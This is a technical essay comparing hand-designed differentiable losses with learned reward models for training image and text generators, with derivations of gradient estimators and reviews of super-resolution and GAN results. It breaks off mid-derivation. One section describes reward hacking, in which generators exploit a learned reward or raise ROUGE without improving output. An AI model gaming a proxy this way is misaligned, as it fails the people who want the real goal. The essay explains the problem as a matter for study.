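# When to hand-design differentiable objectives and when to learn rewards from human judgment

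## Where an objective comes from and how a model learns from it

Engineers train a generative model, a program that produces images or text, by adjusting its parameters to raise or lower a number called the objective. The objective is called a loss if training lowers it and a reward if training raises it. In some tasks, the outcome provides this number, as when a chess program wins or loses a game. There is no such ready-made number for how natural a picture looks or how helpful an answer is. Training can involve millions of trial outputs, far too many for people to rate, so engineers need a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for human judgment. They can write the proxy by hand as a formula, or collect human judgments and train a network to predict them.

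In super-resolution, for example, a network enlarges a blurry photograph. A typical system turns 128 × 128 pixels into 512 × 512, sixteen times as many, so it has to invent most of the detail. Engineers create training data by degrading sharp photographs, and the network learns to restore them. The simplest objective is the average squared difference between the restored pixels and the originals. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), the field's oldest quality measure, is the same error on a logarithmic scale, flipped so that higher is better.

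Unfortunately, many sharp photographs shrink to the same blurry one. A hair might lie one pixel to the left or one to the right, and the guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two, which is a smear. In the experiments of *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network* (2016), squared error duly produced the highest PSNR along with smooth, unconvincing images. People notice. For *SROBB* (2019), 51 people compared photographs from a network trained in three ways. Pixel error alone won 49 votes. Adding an adversarial loss and a standard perceptual loss, which compares images in a space meant to reflect human vision, won 417, and a reworked perceptual loss won 1,212. (Pixel error did respectably on skies, where clouds are smooth anyway.)

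Researchers can also test a measure without training a model on it, by checking how often it ranks images the way people do. In *RefReward-SR*, Song, Quan and colleagues (2026) had annotators rank groups of four enlargements. PSNR matched their preferences 41.8% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. SSIM, a formula that compares local brightness, contrast and structure, reached 51.8%, and LPIPS, a perceptual distance with weights fitted to human comparisons, reached 62.5%. A network trained on the annotators' rankings reached 85.0%, about as often as annotators agreed with one another.

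The comparison slightly favored the network, because it had trained on rankings made under the same instructions, of outputs from the same eight enlargement systems. But when the researchers added outputs from two systems it hadn't trained on, it still reached 80.2%, against 58.8% for LPIPS. None of these percentages shows what happens when a generator trains against the measure.

### Source and use

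Training a model on an objective involves two decisions. The first is whether engineers design the objective or fit it to human judgments. The second is what the model receives from the objective during training. Discussions of this subject often combine the two decisions by contrasting "a hand-written loss" with "reinforcement learning from human feedback". If the objective is differentiable, training can use its gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change to each pixel would alter the score. Whether or not the objective is differentiable, training can instead use only the score, raising the probability of trial outputs that scored well. This is reinforcement learning (RL), and its practitioners call the model a policy.

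| | Model receives the gradient | Model receives only the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed objective** | Perceptual loss between an enlarged photograph and the original | RL on a text-overlap score |
| **Objective learned from human judgments** | Direct reward backpropagation: a reward model's gradient, carried back through an image generator | RL on a reward model's score |

A reward model here is a network trained on human judgments, usually choices between pairs, to score outputs.

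The top right cell has a long history. BLEU and ROUGE are formulas that count the short word sequences a text shares with a reference translation or summary. The counts move in jumps, so they have no useful gradient. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) introduced a way around this for text generation, using REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm, to optimize such scores directly. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained a summarizer on ROUGE with a related method. The cell also includes image work such as *GDPO-SR* (2026), a method for enlarging photographs by RL that uses what its designers call a "manually designed heuristic reward".

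This cell works as a control. It keeps RL but removes the learned reward, which helps to show whether an improvement comes from RL or from the learned reward. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran that comparison on instruction-following language models in *BLEUBERI*. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.3 over four benchmarks before RL, 45.9 after RL on a reward model, and 44.6 after RL on plain BLEU, so most of the gain was possible without a reward model. However, the researchers trained mostly on writing tasks, partly because BLEU tracks human preference well there. It tracks preference poorly in mathematics, where two correct answers may share few words.

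The opposite control keeps the objective fixed and changes how the model learns from it. In *ReDiF*, Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) trained a fast image generator to match a slow one, using a reward that combined four frozen networks, including LPIPS. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, RL reached 18.60 and direct backpropagation 19.76. The RL result varied by 1.63 between random seeds, so the gap is within the noise. With a simpler reward the gap was wider, 18.84 against 21.72. The backpropagation runs also used a shortened gradient to fit in memory, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to RL itself.

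### "Hand-designed" is a matter of degree

Some objectives in the table don't fit neatly into one column. LPIPS counts as designed because engineers chose its form, but its weights come from people's comparisons. An adversarial loss comes from a discriminator, a network that learns from examples to tell real images from generated ones, without human judgments of which look better. BLEU has no trained parts, but when Chang and colleagues computed it against references written by language models, much of the judgment came from the references, and the choice of model mattered a great deal. With references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, people preferred the answer with the higher BLEU more than 72% of the time. With references from a very small model, the figure was 60.9%, below the 65.1% that comes from always picking the longer answer.

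Learned rewards also involve design. Song and colleagues wrote the two criteria their annotators had to apply (faithfulness to the blurry original, and plausibility), rejected about half the candidate annotators for disagreeing with experts, and discarded groups on which the remaining annotators differed too much. Their network therefore predicts judgments that the researchers guided and filtered. Objectives can be roughly sorted by whether the ranking of two outputs depends mostly on a form that engineers chose or mostly on a record of people's choices.

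### Two ways to estimate a gradient

In both columns of the table, the last step is to train the model using the gradient of the average reward, $\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(x)]$, which has to be estimated from samples. Here $x$ is an output, $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $r(x)$ is the reward. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) derives the two standard estimators.

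The pathwise gradient treats a sample as a smooth function of the parameters and some separate noise, $x = g(\epsilon, \theta)$. The chain rule then does the rest:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(x)] = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\!\left[\frac{\partial r}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

The score-function gradient differentiates the probability of the output and leaves the reward alone. Since $\nabla_\theta\, p = p\,\nabla_\theta \log p$,

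$$\nabla_\theta \int p(x;\theta)\,r(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(x;\theta)\big]$$

"Score function" is the statisticians' name for $\nabla_\theta \log p$, not the score that a reward assigns. The score-function estimator uses only the reward's numerical value, so the reward can be discontinuous, and it can come from a black box or a person. According to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), this estimator has higher variance because it ignores the local shape of the objective.

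A small example shows how much this helps. Suppose the output is $x = \theta + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal, and the reward is $-(x-3)^2$, which is highest at $x = 3$. The average reward is $-(\theta-3)^2 - 1$, so its true gradient at $\theta = 0$ is 6.

The pathwise estimate from one sample is $-2(x-3) = 6 - 2\epsilon$, which has mean 6 and variance 4. For the score-function estimate, $\nabla_\theta \log p = \epsilon$, so one sample gives $-(\epsilon-3)^2\epsilon = -\epsilon^3 + 6\epsilon^2 - 9\epsilon$, which also has mean 6. The second, fourth and sixth moments of $\epsilon$ are 1, 3 and 15, so the mean square is $15 + 54 + 108 + 81 = 258$, and subtracting $6^2$ leaves a variance of 222.

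Two draws show the difference. At $\epsilon = 1$ the pathwise estimate is 4 and the score-function estimate is −4. At $\epsilon = -1$ they are 8 and 16. Each method's estimates average 6, but the −4 has the wrong sign. An output of 1 is better than 0, yet the update moves away from it because its reward is negative. The usual remedy is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from every reward. This doesn't change the average estimate, because the mean of $\nabla_\theta \log p$ is zero. With the mean reward of −10 as the baseline, both draws give exactly 6. Estimates from other draws still vary, and the overall variance is 82. The best constant baseline, −12, only reduces it to 78.

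| Estimator | Estimate from one sample | Variance | Samples for a standard error of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathwise | $6 - 2\epsilon$ | 4 | 12 |
| Score-function, mean reward as baseline | $-\epsilon^3 + 6\epsilon^2 + \epsilon$ | 82 | 228 |
| Score-function | $-\epsilon^3 + 6\epsilon^2 - 9\epsilon$ | 222 | 617 |

Averaging $N$ samples divides the variance by $N$, so the score-function estimator needs about 56 samples to match the variance of a single pathwise sample, or 21 with the baseline.

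The gap between the two estimators' variances grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose the output has 1,000 independent pixels like this one and the reward is their sum. The pathwise variance for each pixel's parameter stays at 4. The score-function variance, even with the baseline, rises to 82 + 999 × 38 = 38,044, because random variation in the other 999 pixels affects every estimate. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this growth to the estimator multiplying by the whole reward, including the parts that a given parameter does not affect.

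Mohamed and colleagues show, however, that the ranking can reverse when the objective has sharp features. Adding a fine ripple, $0.2\sin(100x)$, to the reward in the example changes no reward by more than 0.2, but it changes the slope by up to 20 in either direction. The pathwise variance rises from 4 to 204, while the score-function variance with the baseline stays at about 82. A reward model is a trained network, and its slope isn't guaranteed to be as accurate as its value. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), which compares the estimators on a similar Gaussian problem, notes that the pathwise method needs the true gradient or a strong learned substitute to be stable.

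Low variance also doesn't protect against a wrong objective. If the reward model put the peak at 5 when people actually preferred 3, both estimators would average 10, and the pathwise one would need fewer samples to move toward the wrong value.

### How images and text come out of a model

A diffusion model is trained by mixing a clean image $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$, $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, and teaching a network to predict the noise from the mixture. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps. Flow models work in much the same way. Every step is differentiable, so a reward's gradient can pass back from the finished image to the model's parameters. *Bird-SR* (Fan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train a model that enlarges photographs. Backpropagating through every step takes a lot of memory and often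 destabilizes training, so *Bird-SR* sends the gradient through only the last step.

Some methods take another shortcut and score a one-step guess at the finished image, made from a half-denoised one. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) find in *Reward Score Matching* that gradients taken from such guesses have low variance but are badly biased in the early, noisy steps. Estimates that use only the reward's score, and not its gradient, are unbiased, but their variance grows toward the end of denoising. RL can use these estimates on a diffusion model because a step that adds fresh noise has a probability, and the score-function gradient requires nothing else of the generator.

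A language model, by contrast, computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probabilities change smoothly with the model's parameters, but the drawn token either stays the same or changes abruptly. If the probability of "good" rises from 0.300 to 0.301 and the random draw is kept the same, the model almost always produces the same token, so the reward doesn't change and its derivative is zero. Occasionally the token changes and the reward jumps. Neither case gives a usable derivative, so sampling blocks the pathwise gradient even when the reward model is differentiable. The score-function gradient differentiates only the log-probability of the drawn tokens, which is why RL became the standard method for text.

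The obstacle to backpropagation comes from tokens more than from language itself. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, Han, Hu and Liu (2026) use a model that denoises continuous word representations and picks tokens only at the final step. They train a second network to predict, before that step, whether the finished answer will pass an automatic check, and they backpropagate its prediction through the model. This improved the model on four kinds of puzzle, but it also added another learned proxy between the model and the goal.

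### What can go wrong, and what to compare

Reward hacking means raising a proxy's score without improving what people wanted, or while making it worse. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes generators that exploit the quirks of a learned reward model. Designed scores have the same weakness. Paulus and colleagues warned that a summarizer can raise its ROUGE without becoming more readable, so they blended the reward with ordinary next-word training. Song and colleagues trained their photograph enlarger with a reward that combined the learned judge, a sharpness-and-quality score and a penalty for LPIPS distance from the original photograph. When they removed the penalty, all six automatic quality ratings that don't use the original went up, but the LPIPS distance also grew, from 0.32 to 0.40,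 and the invented details drifted further from the photograph the system was supposed to restore.

One way to compare the routes is thus by exploitability, the ease with which training can drive the score away from human approval. A second is by transparency, which is whether a person can see why an output scored well and change the objective if the reason is bad. With BLEU, anyone can list the matching words. The reward model of Song and colleagues writes out its reasons before giving a score, but a network with eight billion parameters still produces the score, and the written reasons may not be what determined it. A third is by the human labels, samples and computing each route requires. Song and colleagues needed at least three qualified annotators for each of 4,699 groups of images to train their reward model. Chang and colleagues needed reference answers instead, and found that computing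 BLEU can be up to 48 times faster than running an eight-billion-parameter reward model.

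## The case for losses designed by hand

In photograph restoration, engineers make the training data by degrading photographs and keeping the originals, so a loss can compare every pixel of the output with the correct one. For a 512 × 512 color picture, reinforcement learning uses one score, while squared error gives each of the picture's 786,432 numbers its own derivative, $2(\hat{x}_i - x_i)$, where $\hat{x}_i$ is the output and $x_i$ the original.

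Backpropagating through a reward model also produces a derivative for every pixel, but hand-designed losses have three advantages over this method. People don't have to judge new outputs when the task changes from enlarging images to denoising them. The loss is lowest when the output matches the original image, which gives training a natural place to stop, whereas a reward model's score can keep rising on images unlike any that people judged. Engineers can also build the loss from several terms, such as one for color and one for texture, and adjust the weight of each.

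The simplest hand-designed loss produces blurry pictures, which is the obvious objection to designing losses by hand. Defenders of this approach can explain precisely why the blur occurs, and most later losses were designed to fix it.

### Why squared error blurs

Suppose a pixel in the original is either 0 (black) or 1 (white), with equal chance, and nothing in the degraded input tells which. A guess $g$ has an expected squared error of

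$$\tfrac{1}{2}g^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-g)^2 = \left(g-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the guess that minimizes expected squared error is 0.5, a gray that never occurs in the original. Its expected error is 0.25, while guessing black or white gives 0.5. A better network doesn't help, because the gray is the optimum. *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (2015) describes a network that built each video frame from coarse to fine, and the frames still came out blurry when it was trained with squared error.

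Absolute error doesn't solve this either, because its expected value here is 0.5 for every guess between 0 and 1, so gray scores the same as a sharp answer. If white is slightly more likely, guessing white every time minimizes the expected error.

Always choosing the most probable answer has its own drawback. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) added noise to grids of handwritten digits in which about one square in eleven was blank, then restored each square to its single most probable original. As the noise grew, more and more of the restored squares were blank, so the collection no longer looked like the originals even though each choice was the best available for its square.

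### Better ways to compare a picture with its original

On textures, squared error can be lower for the output that looks worse. Suppose each pixel in a patch of black and white specks is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. A network could fill the patch with flat gray or with a new random sample of specks. To a person, the new sample looks much like the original and the gray looks wrong. But the expected squared error per pixel is 0.25 for the gray and 0.5 for the new sample.

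SSIM, the oldest of the popular alternatives, compares small neighborhoods. Snell, Ridgeway and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Generate Images With Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used patches of 11 × 11 pixels. With $\mu$ for a patch's mean brightness, $\sigma$ for its standard deviation and $\sigma_{xy}$ for the covariance of the two patches, SSIM is the product of a brightness, a contrast and a structure term. The first two use a formula that equals 1 when two numbers match and falls toward 0 as one outgrows the other:

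$$r(u,v)=\frac{2uv+C}{u^2+v^2+C}$$

The whole measure is then

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=r(\mu_x,\mu_y)\cdot r(\sigma_x,\sigma_y)\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C}$$

The small constant $C$, which can differ from term to term, prevents division by zero. A multi-scale version, MS-SSIM, repeats the contrast and structure comparisons on progressively smaller copies of the images. The gradient has a simple closed form. Snell and colleagues needed no human ratings for training, yet people still preferred reconstructions from models trained with SSIM to those from models trained with squared error for 86.25% of images.

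On the specks, flat gray has no contrast, so SSIM's middle term is almost zero and so is the product. The new sample has the right brightness and contrast, but its specks fall in different places, so its covariance with the original averages zero and its SSIM is also near zero. SSIM therefore removes the preference for gray but doesn't favor the new sample, which is the better answer. It also depends on the two pictures lining up.

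A loss can instead compare what a trained network computes from the two pictures. Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, used VGG, a network trained to classify photographs by the objects in them. They fed it the output $\hat{y}$ and the original $y$, and took the squared distance between its internal values $\phi_j$ at some layer $j$, which has $C_j$ channels of $H_j \times W_j$ values:

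$$\ell_{\text{feat}}(\hat{y},y)=\frac{1}{C_jH_jW_j}\,\lVert\phi_j(\hat{y})-\phi_j(y)\rVert_2^2$$

VGG stays frozen and only carries the gradient back to the generator. To find out what information each layer discards, Johnson and colleagues searched for pictures that matched a photograph at that layer alone. Pictures matched at an early layer looked identical to the photograph, while those matched at a late layer kept the content and overall layout but lost color, texture and exact shape. For super-resolution, they trained one network to match a fairly early VGG layer and an otherwise identical one on pixel error. The VGG-trained network recovered eyelashes and a horse's legs much better, though it left a faint cross-hatch pattern. It sharpened the horse and rider but left the trees behind them soft, possibly because VGG had learned to respond more to objects.

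Where in a layer the loss compares images also matters. VGG sets negative values to zero after each layer. In *ESRGAN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2018) found that only 11.17% of the values in a deep layer were still nonzero for a photograph of a baboon. The zeroed values gave the generator nothing to learn from. Comparing the values just before negatives were set to zero produced sharper edges and more accurate brightness.

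LPIPS adds a small amount of human judgment. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected 484,000 judgments, most of them answers to one question: which of two distorted patches is closer to the original? They kept VGG frozen and fitted one weight for each of its 1,472 channels in five layers. With $\hat{y}^l_{hw}$ for the normalized values at layer $l$ and position $(h,w)$ in the original $x$, and $\hat{y}^l_{0hw}$ for those in the distorted copy $x_0$, the distance is

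$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\lVert w_l\odot(\hat{y}^l_{hw}-\hat{y}^l_{0hw})\rVert_2^2$$

*Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) calls this a generalization of the VGG loss. Before any fitting, three classification networks agreed with people's choices 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for squared error and 63.1% for SSIM. People scored only 73.9%, so the best network closed about half the gap between squared error and human performance.

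A result from Zhang and colleagues supports designing most of the objective by hand. When they used human judgments to retrain the whole network instead of only fitting the channel weights, the metric's agreement with people rose on the kinds of distortion it had trained on. But on the outputs of real image-processing systems, agreement was lower than with fitted weights alone. With those data, the metric generalized better when engineers fixed its form and human judgments set only the channel weights.

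LPIPS still compares the two pictures place by place, which is a problem for texture. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed DISTS to tolerate a new sample of the same texture. It averages each VGG channel over the whole picture before comparing. For channel $j$ of layer $i$, a texture term compares the averages, using the formula $r$ from SSIM, and a structure term compares how the channel varies across the two pictures:

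$$l_{ij}=r(\mu_x,\mu_y),\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C}$$

$$D(x,y)=1-\sum_{i,j}\left(\alpha_{ij}\,l_{ij}+\beta_{ij}\,s_{ij}\right)$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ sum to 1. Ding and colleagues fitted them simultaneously to match human quality ratings and to make the distance between two crops of the same texture small. The fitting took about an hour on one graphics card.

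The absolute difference between neighboring pixels is a hand-made feature that shows why averaging first helps. On the specks, this difference is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so its average is 0.5. A new sample of specks has the same average, but flat gray has an average of 0.

| Comparison with the original specks | Flat gray | New sample of specks |
|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel error (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
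| SSIM (higher is better) | about 0 | about 0 |
| Neighbor difference, squared error place by place (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Neighbor difference, averaged first, then the texture term of DISTS (higher is better) | about 0 | about 1 |

VGG has many channels, and most respond to more than neighboring pixels, so the tie in the third row is only an illustration. But the real measures differ in the same direction. When ten people ranked 15 versions of each of ten textures, the rank correlation with their rankings was 0.91 for DISTS, 0.39 for LPIPS and 0.31 for SSIM.

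DISTS averages over the whole picture, so it can't show where the errors are. Averaging could also make it treat two different pictures as the same, so Ding and colleagues included the raw pixels as an extra layer, which makes the original the only picture at distance zero. They checked this by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels to reduce the distance to a photograph. Minimizing DISTS recovered the photograph, while minimizing LPIPS left visible artifacts. Ding, Ma and colleagues ran this check on 17 measures in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (2020), and many produced a picture that looked worse than the starting point.

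### A loss that learns what real pictures look like

The adversarial loss drops the comparison with a particular original. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other; the combination is known as a GAN. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a picture is real. The generator $G$ turns noise $z$ into pictures and tries to make that estimate wrong:

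$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

If $p_g$ is the distribution of generated pictures, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

In the earlier example, the real pixel is always 0 or 1, never 0.5, so $p_{\text{data}}(0.5)=0$ and $D^*(0.5)=0$. The ideal discriminator therefore classifies every gray output as fake. If the generator instead produces 0 and 1 equally often, $D^*=\tfrac12$ for both values and the discriminator does no better than chance.

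The whole objective, which the generator is trained to lower, is 0 for a generator that always outputs gray, −0.95 for one that always outputs black, and −1.39, or $-\log 4$, for one that matches the data. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that $-\log 4$ is the minimum and that only an exact match reaches it. In theory, the loss therefore penalizes both blur and repeating one safe picture.

Adversarial training is harder in practice than in theory. A discriminator that confidently rejects every generated sample gives the generator almost no gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues had the generator maximize $\log D(G(z))$, which has the same solution and a stronger gradient early in training. If the generator trains too long against an outdated discriminator, it can collapse onto a few outputs. The proof of convergence assumes that training can adjust the distributions directly, and *NIPS 2016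 Tutorial* (2017) acknowledges that the proof doesn't apply to networks trained through their parameters. The claim that designed losses train stably therefore holds much better for SSIM or LPIPS than for the adversarial loss.

A loss can use a discriminator's features without training the discriminator against the network that produces the images. In *Training a Task-Specific Image Reconstruction Loss* (2021), Mustafa, Mikhailiuk and colleagues trained a set of small discriminators for each task on a single photograph, with noise or compression damage added to suit the task. They then froze the discriminators and compared their internal values for the output and the original, as the VGG loss does. This loss needed no new ratings and took 4.2 MB of memory, against 58.9 MB for VGG. It also worked without an added squared-error term, which the VGG and LPIPS losses both needed in the team's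 experiments.

### Why one term is not enough

For years researchers treated blur as a defect of PSNR and looked for a better measure of distance to the original. Blau and Michaeli proved that no such measure can remove the problem on its own. They separated distortion, the average distance between an output and its original, from perceptual quality, which they defined as how closely the distribution of outputs matches that of real pictures. An ideal observer trying to tell outputs from real pictures succeeds with probability

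$$p_{\text{success}}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,d_{\text{TV}}(p_X,p_{\hat X})$$

where $d_{\text{TV}}$, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

The black-or-white pixel shows the tradeoff. A network that always answers gray has an error of 0.25, and the observer is right every time. A network that flips a coin between black and white has an error of 0.5, and the observer does no better than chance. If a network answers gray half the time and flips the coin otherwise, its error is 0.375 and the observer is right 75% of the time. No method can do better than mixing the two strategies in some proportion, because the input contains no information about the pixel.

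The general result covers any degradation that destroys information and any measure of distortion. If one restoration method uniquely minimizes the distortion, its outputs may match the distribution of real pictures in a particular problem, but an arbitrarily small change to the problem can break the match. If several methods tie for the minimum, at least one of them fails to match. For nearly every measure of the gap between the two distributions, the best achievable realism improves or stays the same as the permitted distortion grows, because a looser limit on distortion rules out fewer methods.

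Under the theorem, the tradeoff between distortion and realism can be steeper for some distortion measures than for others. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 super-resolution systems using six distortion measures and found that no system had both low distortion and high realism under any of them. The tradeoff tended to be milder for measures that capture what is in the picture.

They also showed that, for squared error, perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum error, a loss of 3 decibels of PSNR. Drawing at random from the possible originals, in proportion to their probability given the input, achieves perfect realism within that bound. The coin flip has exactly twice the minimum error. "Perfect" here describes the distribution of outputs, so a picture can look entirely real and still show the wrong face.

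This gives designers a reason to add a second term that compares distributions, such as an adversarial loss. A fixed realism score would be a poor substitute by itself, since the generator could maximize it by producing only the top-scoring pictures. Blau and Michaeli trained denoisers on squared error plus $\lambda$ times an adversarial loss. As they raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.3, the outputs went from blurry and accurate to sharp and less accurate, and the denoisers' error and realism stayed close to the theoretical limit. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how compression theory uses the same idea, adding a limit on perceptual quality to Shannon's tradeoff between file size and distortion.

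### The usual combination

ESRGAN, which won part of a 2018 super-resolution contest that judged perceptual quality, used a recipe that is still common:

$$L_G=L_{\text{percep}}+0.005\,L_{\text{adv}}+0.01\,L_1$$

$L_{\text{percep}}$ is the VGG loss, $L_{\text{adv}}$ the adversarial loss and $L_1$ the absolute pixel error. The terms have different units, so a weight of 0.005 doesn't mean the adversarial loss has little influence. The discriminator estimates whether a real picture looks more realistic than the average generated one, instead of judging each picture alone.

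Wang and colleagues first trained the generator only on absolute pixel error. This kept it away from bad solutions and gave the discriminator reasonable pictures from the start, so its training could focus on texture instead of on rejecting black or noisy frames.

The weight on one term of a loss can decide which output is best. For the black-or-white pixel, take squared error plus $\lambda$ times the total variation distance. Gray has an expected loss of $0.25+\lambda$ and the coin flip has 0.5, so the best answer changes from gray to the coin flip, which is sharp, when $\lambda$ passes 0.25. Real problems usually change more gradually, but retraining to find a good balance takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues instead averaged the parameters of the pixel-trained network and the final one, which let them adjust the sharpness of the output by changing the proportions, without further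 training.

With separate loss terms, researchers can also measure what each one contributes. In *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a newer network using ESRGAN's loss weights, with a DISTS-style loss as the perceptual term. They scored the enlarged images with four automatic quality metrics that don't compare them with the originals.

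| Loss in the second stage of training | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Perceptual | 59.37 |
| Perceptual and pixel | 58.83 |
| Perceptual and adversarial | 61.80 |
| All three | 62.09 |

A network trained on pixel error alone scored 51.98, and the original photographs scored 64.36. The adversarial term removed most of the checkerboard artifacts that the perceptual loss had introduced. The pixel term added little at this stage, perhaps because the network had already trained on it in the first stage.

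### Why the adversarial loss did poorly for text

A discriminator's gradient can't pass through a sampled token, as explained earlier, so the first text GANs used the discriminator's output as a reward for REINFORCE. This gave up the main advantage of a differentiable loss. These GANs were meant to fix exposure bias, the mismatch between ordinary training, where a model continues human text, and use, where it continues its own.

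Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) found in *Language GANs Falling Short* that much of the reported progress came from the way researchers measured it. Many studies scored the quality of sentences but ignored their variety, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating one good sentence. Ordinary models can also trade variety for quality if researchers lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favors likely words.

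On a synthetic test where lower is better, four published GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74. An ordinary model scored 9.40 at the standard temperature and 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4. For a fairer comparison, Caccia and colleagues measured the quality and variety of each model's output across a range of temperatures. They used 300 trials to tune their own GAN and 50 to tune the ordinary model, but the ordinary model still produced better quality at every level of variety. One GAN-like method that avoided RL matched it on synthetic data but did worse on real text.

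The result is evidence against adversarial training, but little evidence against designed losses. Ordinary language-model training minimizes $-\log p(\text{next token})$, a differentiable formula that gives a signal at every token and needs no human ratings. It also avoids the blur that pixel losses produce, which occurs because the network has to output a single value for each pixel. If the next word is "black" or "white" with equal chance, the best prediction gives each a probability of one half, and sampling then produces one word or the other. A discriminator therefore had much less to correct in text than in images.

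*InitialGAN* (2022) reported the first text GAN to beat ordinary training without using it for pretraining. The model uses continuous representations of words. But it has to generate its own earlier words during training, so it can't process all positions of a text in parallel as a Transformer does. *InitialGAN* lists slow training on large datasets as a major limitation.

### Where these losses are in use

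Many image generators now run in a compressed space. They rely on an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and restores them, and the autoencoder depends on these losses. Each training picture serves as its own reference. Because compression discards detail, training with squared error alone would make the restored pictures blurry. The generator's images would be blurry too, since they pass through the same restoring half of the network. Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace the combination of pixel, perceptual and adversarial terms through image generation, citing, among others, the autoencoder that Esser and colleagues published in 2021.

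They also cite work by Sauer and colleagues from 2024 on distillation, which trains a fast generator to reproduce in a few steps what a diffusion model does in many. The diffusion model's pictures can serve as references. Blur is a problem again because, with few steps, the generator's output must be determined early, when many finished pictures are still possible. An adversarial loss pushes the generator to produce one of them.

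Image restoration is still where designed losses fit best. Jo, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Straight to Reality*, call LPIPS-type losses standard there. Their system restores damaged faces in five steps and handles tasks such as denoising and colorization in three. They added a perceptual loss because a few-step flow model trained on squared error alone risks reverting to blurry, averaged images.

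Jo and colleagues also found that the two terms interfere. In the early, noisy steps, the gradient that improves the structure often points against the one that improves the look. When this happens, they remove the opposing part of the structural gradient. They also increase the perceptual weight as the noise falls. Engineers can set the weights separately, but both terms still act on the same parameters.

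### What the losses need

Most designed losses require a reference, and people who use them accept this. It is no burden when engineers made the degraded picture themselves. But if someone asks an image generator for a fox reading a newspaper, there is no original to compare with. Even where an original exists, most of these measures count any departure from it as an error, including an improvement. (VIF, an older measure based on information theory, is an exception: it can rate an output above its reference.)

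The adversarial loss needs only a collection of real examples, but it trains the generator to match them, including their flaws. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the optimal generator reproduces the distribution of its training data, so one trained on ordinary snapshots would produce badly lit photos exactly as often as they appear in the training set.

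## The case for backpropagating through a learned reward

People can choose the better of two pictures of a fox reading a newspaper without an original to check against, and a reward model trained on such choices can score any new picture. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 136,892 comparisons for *ImageReward* and trained a reward model on most of them. On held-out pairs, the model picked the annotators' preferred image 65.1% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other.

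A reward model is a neural network, so we can compute the gradient of its score with respect to every pixel of a new picture. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) argue that reinforcement learning (RL) discards this useful information. RL uses only the scores, such as 5.9 for one picture of the fox and 6.2 for another, so it takes many trials to determine what made the difference. The gradient shows how to change each picture to raise its score.

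The argument holds only if the reward model's gradient is accurate, not just its score, and there is a practical way to backpropagate that gradient from the finished image to the generator's parameters. Most methods in this section try to meet the second condition.

### The gradient through many steps

A flow model starts from noise, $x_N$, and takes $N$ steps to reach an image, $x_0$. At step $i$ the network computes a velocity $v_\theta(x_i)$, which points toward more noise, and the sampler moves a distance $h_i$ the other way:

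$$x_{i-1}=x_i-h_i\,v_\theta(x_i)$$

The parameters $\theta$ affect $x_{i-1}$ directly, through the velocity at this step, and indirectly, through $x_i$, which earlier steps produced with the same parameters. The chain rule adds the two effects:

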